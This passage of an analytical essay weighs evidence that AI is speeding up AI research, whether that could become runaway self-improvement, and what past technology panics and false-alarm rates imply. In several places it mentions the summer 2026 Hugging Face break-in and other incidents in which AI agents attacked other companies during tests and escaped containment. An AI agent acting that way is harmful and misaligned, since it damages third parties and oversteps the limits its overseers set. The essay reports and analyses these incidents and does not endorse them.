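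METR has some claim to that trust, because it had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning on this subject. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

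Anthropic's public statements have also been more cautious than its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, with little indication of how close to two its estimate was. In the private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

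This evidence changes the result of the timing test for insiders. Progress at Anthropic had been faster for about nine months when employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and for almost a year when Coxon resigned. Mowshowitz points out that people with inside information had been loudly warning about it all along. The employees' alarm therefore fits the internal record of progress much better than the public's concern fits the public record. But the Hugging Face break-in happened the same summer and could have caused most of the alarm without any acceleration.

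#### From faster coding to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. If research output depends equally on code and everything else, it grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Kwa assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI instead writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold and output only doubles. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

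Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the other end and asks how much faster researchers must be working if progress as a whole has doubled. She also works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Her argument has four steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If each had contributed half, for example, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
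2. Better methods require both researchers' work and computer time for experiments. If the two matter equally and computer time doesn't grow any faster, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need still more help just to keep up the new pace.
4. This brings the total to perhaps ten times, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside.

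Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, but this is weak confirmation. In METR's May survey (2026), participants said that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People may be reporting how quickly they finish tasks, including some they would never have bothered with before.

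Cotra's result also depends heavily on her starting point. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, and computing power and better methods each contributed half, methods have to improve 1.8 times as fast. Researchers would then have to work about 3.2 times as fast, which would still be remarkable but is far less than ten times.

#### What agents can do in real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working inside the company finished 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

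A 46% success rate implies a 50% time horizon of perhaps two to four hours on OpenAI's own work, much shorter than the full work week METR measured for GPT-6 Astra. Naam (2026) argues from such gaps in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous graphs are misleading. He estimates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. METR's tasks are tidy and come with complete instructions, so a large gap is unsurprising.

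It is less clear whether AI is also improving more slowly at real work. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. But the success rate on OpenAI's tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which nearly triples the odds of success. If success on these tasks falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's did on METR's, the time horizon grew about 3.7 times over that period (2.85^(1/0.8)). That is a doubling every 3.7 months, almost the same as METR's latest figure. Choosing a different success rate and different months can therefore reverse the conclusion.

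OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents. The figures understate progress if the researchers assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suited the agents.

Epoch AI used a stricter test, comparing models' finished work with the standard it expects of its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met that standard on any task drawn from the organization's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and Astra 65%, although their scores on Epoch AI's index are roughly equal. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

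METR's November update points to the same weakness. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can most easily train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, but it may take months to see that a research direction is good.

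These results are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic. An assistant whose work always needs correcting can still save an expert a lot of time, especially if the expert can run hundreds at once. But the results are evidence against the idea that AI already does research by itself. People still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and by Amdahl's law the time this takes limits the overall speed-up.

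### What would count as runaway growth?

Feedback becomes runaway growth only if each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, even though the next one is harder to find.

Suppose that AI capability takes four months to double, and that the better AI then speeds up research by 50%, but the remaining ideas are harder, so the next doubling needs 20% more work. That doubling takes 4 × 1.2/1.5 = 3.2 months. If the same thing keeps happening, the doublings take 4, 3.2, 2.56 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months, however many there are. In practice, the supply of chips or the time needed for experiments would eventually end the process, perhaps after AI had become extremely powerful.

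If the work grows by 50% as well, every doubling takes four months and growth is fast but steady. If it grows by more, progress slows again, even though AI is still helping.

The METR assessment compares one earlier pace with one later pace, so it can't distinguish between these cases. A single step up to a higher speed would also produce a ratio of 1.9. Mowshowitz lists estimates for Anthropic that rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 within a couple of months. Each estimates an average over much the same period, so the increase doesn't show that the pace itself rose by that much in a few weeks.

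METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data on AI-led research, expects Claude to lead that research by mid-2027. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Both results assume that the trend continues, which is disputed.

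*METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that growth would slow that year or in 2027. It attributed the faster growth since 2024 to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, and expected that spending to rise less quickly once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November shows little sign of a slowdown yet.

Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as seeing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. It told investors in November that it might soon meet this definition, and Cotra thinks it already has. Meeting it would indicate a large speed-up but not necessarily a runaway one, since a company could reach the doubled pace and stay there for years.

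Evidence of runaway growth would be faster progress in a third period than in the second, and faster still in a fourth, while computing power and staff grew no faster than before. If METR returned to Anthropic in the autumn of 2027 and again found progress at about twice the old rate, feedback would have sped up progress without causing runaway growth. If it found progress at four times the old rate, with no matching surge in chips or hiring, the result would be much harder to explain without runaway growth.

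## What earlier technology panics and false alarms suggest

Nobody has yet repeated METR's measurement at Anthropic to see whether the acceleration there is continuing. In the meantime, many people judge warnings about AI by how earlier alarms turned out. Sceptics cite old fears of novels, jazz and coffee, while worried people cite tobacco and leaded gasoline.

### How a panic is supposed to unfold

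The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the idea of a moral panic in his 1972 book about Britain's reaction to seaside fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) summarizes the stages. The media exaggerate a fairly minor incident, and public figures condemn some group, which Cohen called "folk devils", as a threat to society's values. Experts then offer explanations and remedies, and the authorities respond with harsher punishments, surveillance or new laws. The laws and the stigma often remain after the outrage has faded.

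In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a cycle specific to technology. A new device or medium worries parents and politicians, who ask scientists whether it is harmful. The scientists start almost from scratch and work too slowly to answer before attention moves to the next technology. In Orben's account, the fears can fade without anyone finding out whether they were true.

In the "Tech Panic Cycle" they set out for the Center for Data Innovation, an industry-funded think tank, Grady and Castro assume that fears about new technologies are overblown. In their account, fear is low while few people know about a technology, then rises as campaigners, threatened industries and journalists spread alarm. It falls once people use the technology and see its benefits, and eventually everyone moves on. In May 2023 they placed generative AI in the stage of rising panic.

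| Account | Prediction | What happened with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Alarm flares up and dies down but leaves laws behind | Fear of extinction fell in 2024, then returned; Trump revoked Biden's order, but some state laws remain |
| Orben | Research comes too late, and worry moves to a newer technology | Some research came late, but the worry stayed on AI |
| Grady and Castro | Fear falls as people use the technology | Use spread widely, but general concern stayed near its 2023 level |

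The 2024 lull fits both Cohen's account and the Tech Panic Cycle, but the return of alarm fits neither very well. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts roughly one wave of safety alarm a year since the 2023 pause letter. That count is one observer's impression, but it fits a pattern of repeated waves better than a single rise and fall.

Grady and Castro allow for "micropanics" after the peak, so they could call 2026 one of those. They also give no timetable for the cycle. They start their history of printed books with a fifteenth-century abbot who defended copying by hand, and place the height of hysteria between 1863 and 1897. Almost anything that happens in three years is compatible with a cycle that can last for centuries, so the dip in 2024 was weak evidence for it.

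Orben's point about slow research fits better. OpenAI worried in 2019 that people would use GPT-2 for propaganda, but Goldstein and colleagues published their experiment on GPT-3 propaganda only in 2024, when much better models were already on sale. Testing has since become quicker in some areas. Britain's AI Security Institute published its results on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability shortly after Anthropic announced the model.

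### When company leaders raise the alarm

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that alarm about AI departs from Cohen's pattern in two ways. The people sounding the alarm include the heads, chief scientists and major investors of the leading AI companies, whereas Cohen's campaigners condemned other people's behaviour. The target is also an imagined, superhuman version of a commercial product rather than a marginalized group.

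The first difference matters regardless of the companies' motives. A newspaper editor in 1964 knew little about the mods and had nothing to lose by condemning them. AI executives know far more about their products than the public does, and they have more to gain or lose from what people believe about those products. Cohen's model is therefore little help in judging whether to trust the executives or how long the alarm will last.

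Luccioni and LaCroix call the alarm a moral panic and say companies encourage it as marketing. They define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, so their argument holds only if the danger is small, and the companies' motives can't establish that it is.

They describe the Hugging Face break-in as a case of agents going online to examine datasets, and complain that talk of rogue AI made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable quirks. They have a good point about responsibility, and California's lawsuit also blames inadequate safeguards. But even if OpenAI was at fault for failing to contain the agents, the agents could still have been dangerous.

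They are more convincing about the confusion over what people are protesting. Posters at demonstrations show everything from killer robots to figures on chatbots' water use. Activists have thrown acid-filled balloons at a data center under construction in Amsterdam, and authorities from San Francisco to Thailand have temporarily halted data-center construction. Cohen would expect some of those restrictions to outlast the anger. If they do, they will have resulted from several grievances, some of them unrelated to runaway AI.

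### The argument from past mistakes

People who dismiss the warnings often rely on an argument like this:

1. People feared many earlier technologies.
2. Those fears nearly always proved wrong.
3. The fear of AI is a fear of the same kind.
4. So the fear of AI is probably wrong too.

The first premise is true, but the second depends on who draws up the list. Grady and Castro chose books, recorded sound and film because, like generative AI, they made creative work cheaper to produce. Those comparisons are sensible for fears about art but much less useful for fears about AI agents that hack into companies.

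Even in these examples, some of the fears came true. Sound films put thousands of cinema musicians out of work. The American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings in 1942 and ended the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro present this as fear deflating, but the musicians had a real complaint and won compensation for it. Coffee is a poor example too. Charles II of England tried to close the coffee houses in 1675 because he thought they encouraged sedition, and people did later plan revolutions in cafés.

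Lists of foolish fears also have a survivorship problem. People stop calling a warning a panic once it proves right, so asbestos and cigarettes don't appear on the list. Someone looking for a foolish fear will find one whether 5% or 95% of past fears were foolish, so the example is almost no evidence about the next fear. A fear picked at random would be slightly better evidence, but still only one case.

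People who are worried about AI make the same mistake in reverse. They often point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms about a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example refutes anyone who is completely certain that superintelligence is impossible, but it doesn't make superintelligence likely, because experts have also correctly called many things impossible.

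The third premise is the hardest to defend. AI resembles film because it entertains people, pesticides because it has side effects, and nuclear weapons because governments race to build it. Each comparison suggests a different rate of false alarms, and none of the earlier technologies could write computer code or plan an attack.

### How often alarms prove false

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is the best-known attempt to count false alarms. It collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation or unfounded scares, and found that only four were false alarms. Hansen and Tickner give the full list in a later chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

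| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms concerned swine flu, food irradiation and a disease of corn. Almost a third of the risks turned out to be real, which is striking because critics had picked the 88 cases to show that regulators overreact. Because of that selection, four in 88 is not the general rate of false alarms.

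The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because a case counts only if regulators acted and scientists later became highly confident that the risk did not exist. The scare over autism and the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine is excluded because no government restricted the vaccine, although it is what most people mean by a false alarm. Safety is also hard to prove. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer.

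The false-alarm rate depends heavily on whether the unsettled cases are included. Without them, there are four false alarms and 28 real risks, a rate of 12.5%. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false raises the rate to 15 in 43, or 35%. That is probably too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the review labels highly uncertain risks as real, for example when it treats regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements or an ambiguous statistical association as a proven cause. The review's list partly supports this complaint, because it counts as a real risk the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which American food regulators consider safe. The review is good evidence that critics dismiss warnings as false alarms too readily, but weaker evidence that false alarms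 are rare.

*True Warnings and False Alarms*, in *Resources*, reviews a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur that uses a less one-sided sample. Mazur took 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had listed in the 1970s, and judged a generation later whether each warning was valid. He found that 18 were valid and 13 were mistaken, a false-alarm rate of 42%.

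Mazur also looked for features that separated the two groups. Warnings were more often right if they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from officials or campaigners. They were also more often right if they appeared when other health scares weren't already in the news. Hyped warnings were as likely to be valid as the rest. If that holds for AI, then even if the press and the companies exaggerate the danger, that is no reason to think the warnings are false.

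Mazur's other clues give mixed results. METR's measurements resemble ordinary research, but Jacob Coxon's posts don't, and the posts reached a public already angry about data centers. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book warning about the pesticide DDT, would have done badly on both clues, because Carson wrote it as a journalist, soon after a false alarm over contaminated cranberries and a true one over the drug thalidomide.

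#### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and every previous new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford set aside $135 million for vaccines to protect the whole population.

The swine flu epidemic feared in 1976 never came, but about 40 million Americans were vaccinated against it, and the programme caused some deaths. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision to vaccinate was an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time.

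But in 1976 one member of the government's advisory committee suggested a more cautious option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials rejected this during a break in the meeting, without an open discussion, because they feared that distribution would take too long. The tools that "Pacing the Frontier" asked for are a similar precaution, and they too work only if people can put them to use quickly enough once the danger is clear.

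### When people act on the warning

Some alarms look false only because people heeded them. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meats, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. In 1978 American regulators required producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders the reaction. They didn't ban nitrites, because nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the cancer-causing chemicals. Critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times.

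The year-2000 computer bug is the most famous case. Programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, which meant that many computers might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the faults. When midnight passed with few serious failures, many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

The lack of serious Y2K failures couldn't by itself show whether the preparations had been necessary. A better test is to compare countries that prepared thoroughly with countries that didn't. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States but also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. This comparison isn't decisive, because some of those countries depended less on computers, and all of them benefited from repairs that software companies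 had already made.

Engineers also had advantages in 1999 that nobody has with AI. They knew the deadline, understood the fault, and could set a computer's clock forward to see what would break. There is no comparable test for how a future AI model will behave, and no agreed date after which people could stop worrying. If AI companies tighten their security and no swarm of agents causes a disaster, people will probably argue about why it didn't happen for much longer than they argued about the year 2000.

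### A calculation with past alarms and new evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much weight the record of past alarms deserves. It starts with the odds that a warning is right, judging only by similar warnings in the past, and multiplies them by the strength of the new evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the warning is right / chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

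Suppose someone warns that AI agents will do serious damage within a few years without anyone ordering it, and that 10% of comparable past warnings were right. Suppose also that the chance of seeing incidents like the summer 2026 break-ins by now was 50% if the warning is right and 10% if it is wrong. The break-ins are then five times as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong.

Out of 1,000 such warnings, 100 would be right. Incidents of this kind would accompany 50 of the right warnings and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so the chance that this warning is right is 50 in 140, or 36%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting probabilities and evidence.

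| Share of past warnings that were right | Evidence 5 times likelier if the warning is wrong | Evidence 5 times likelier if it is right | Evidence 20 times likelier if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (Mazur's cases) | 22% | 87% | 97% |
| 10% | 2% | 36% | 69% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5% | 17% |

The record of past alarms, such as those about coffee and jazz, matters a great deal when the evidence is moderately strong. Replacing Mazur's 58% with 10% then lowers the probability that the warning is correct from 87% to 36%. If the evidence were 1,000 times more likely if the warning were correct than if it were false, the record would hardly matter, because the two probabilities would be 99.9% and 99.1%.

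Choosing the numbers is the hard part. The warnings Mazur studied already had some evidence behind them when they reached the news, so only evidence that is unusual for such a warning should change the odds further. The break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models are also too similar to count as three independent pieces of evidence, each multiplying the odds by five.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the warning. The same break-ins would be much weaker evidence if the warning were about human extinction.

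### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case that AI will resemble earlier technologies, without relying on a list of silly past fears. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that AI may be as important as electricity but argues that its effects will take decades to arrive.

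"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between better AI methods, products that use those methods, and people's adoption of the products. A breakthrough in methods can be sudden, but turning it into a reliable product takes longer, and organizations then have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

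Safety concerns also slow adoption. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help find undiagnosed patients. Errors like this make hospitals cautious. Use is light even in ordinary work. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

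If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will have time to adapt, and fears of a sudden loss of control are out of proportion. The lack of widespread job losses so far is what they would expect.

The main reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, comes from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. While hospitals hesitated over sepsis tools, doctors started asking ChatGPT, and one study found that 76% of them had used it for clinical decisions. That figure counts a doctor who asks one question a month the same as one who asks fifty a day, a weakness Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out.

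The team's more important argument is that a few AI companies could bring about runaway progress without waiting for others to adopt AI. Those companies are expert users of their own models and face little regulation. Electricity offers no precedent for this, because generators didn't design better generators. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself in this way within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems could overcome many obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere.

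The two sides have since come closer to agreeing on what would settle the matter. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds unless a development such as self-improving AI breaks with the past, and he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It will study the prospects of self-improvement and the bottlenecks they expect to slow its effects.

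The slow effects of AI so far don't settle whether it is like earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) points out that an unusual technology could also start gradually. Wrong guesses about AI's social effects don't settle the question either, because powerful technologies from cars to social media have always had effects that were hard to predict, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

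Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. But Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate comparison, on questions from that summer, in which the ten best bots only tied with ten professional forecasters. The prediction has held so far, though the professionals' lead shrank from 20 points per question to almost nothing in just over a year.

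The Hugging Face break-in is a more serious problem for the essay, which assumes that the risks of AI come mainly from using it rather than developing it. Those agents attacked other companies during a test, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption offered no protection. However, the essay also recommends ordinary engineering precautions, such as limiting each program's access, monitoring it and stopping it automatically when something goes wrong. OpenAI responded to its failures with similar measures, and how well they hold against more capable models will be a better test of the essay's argument than any comparison with electricity.
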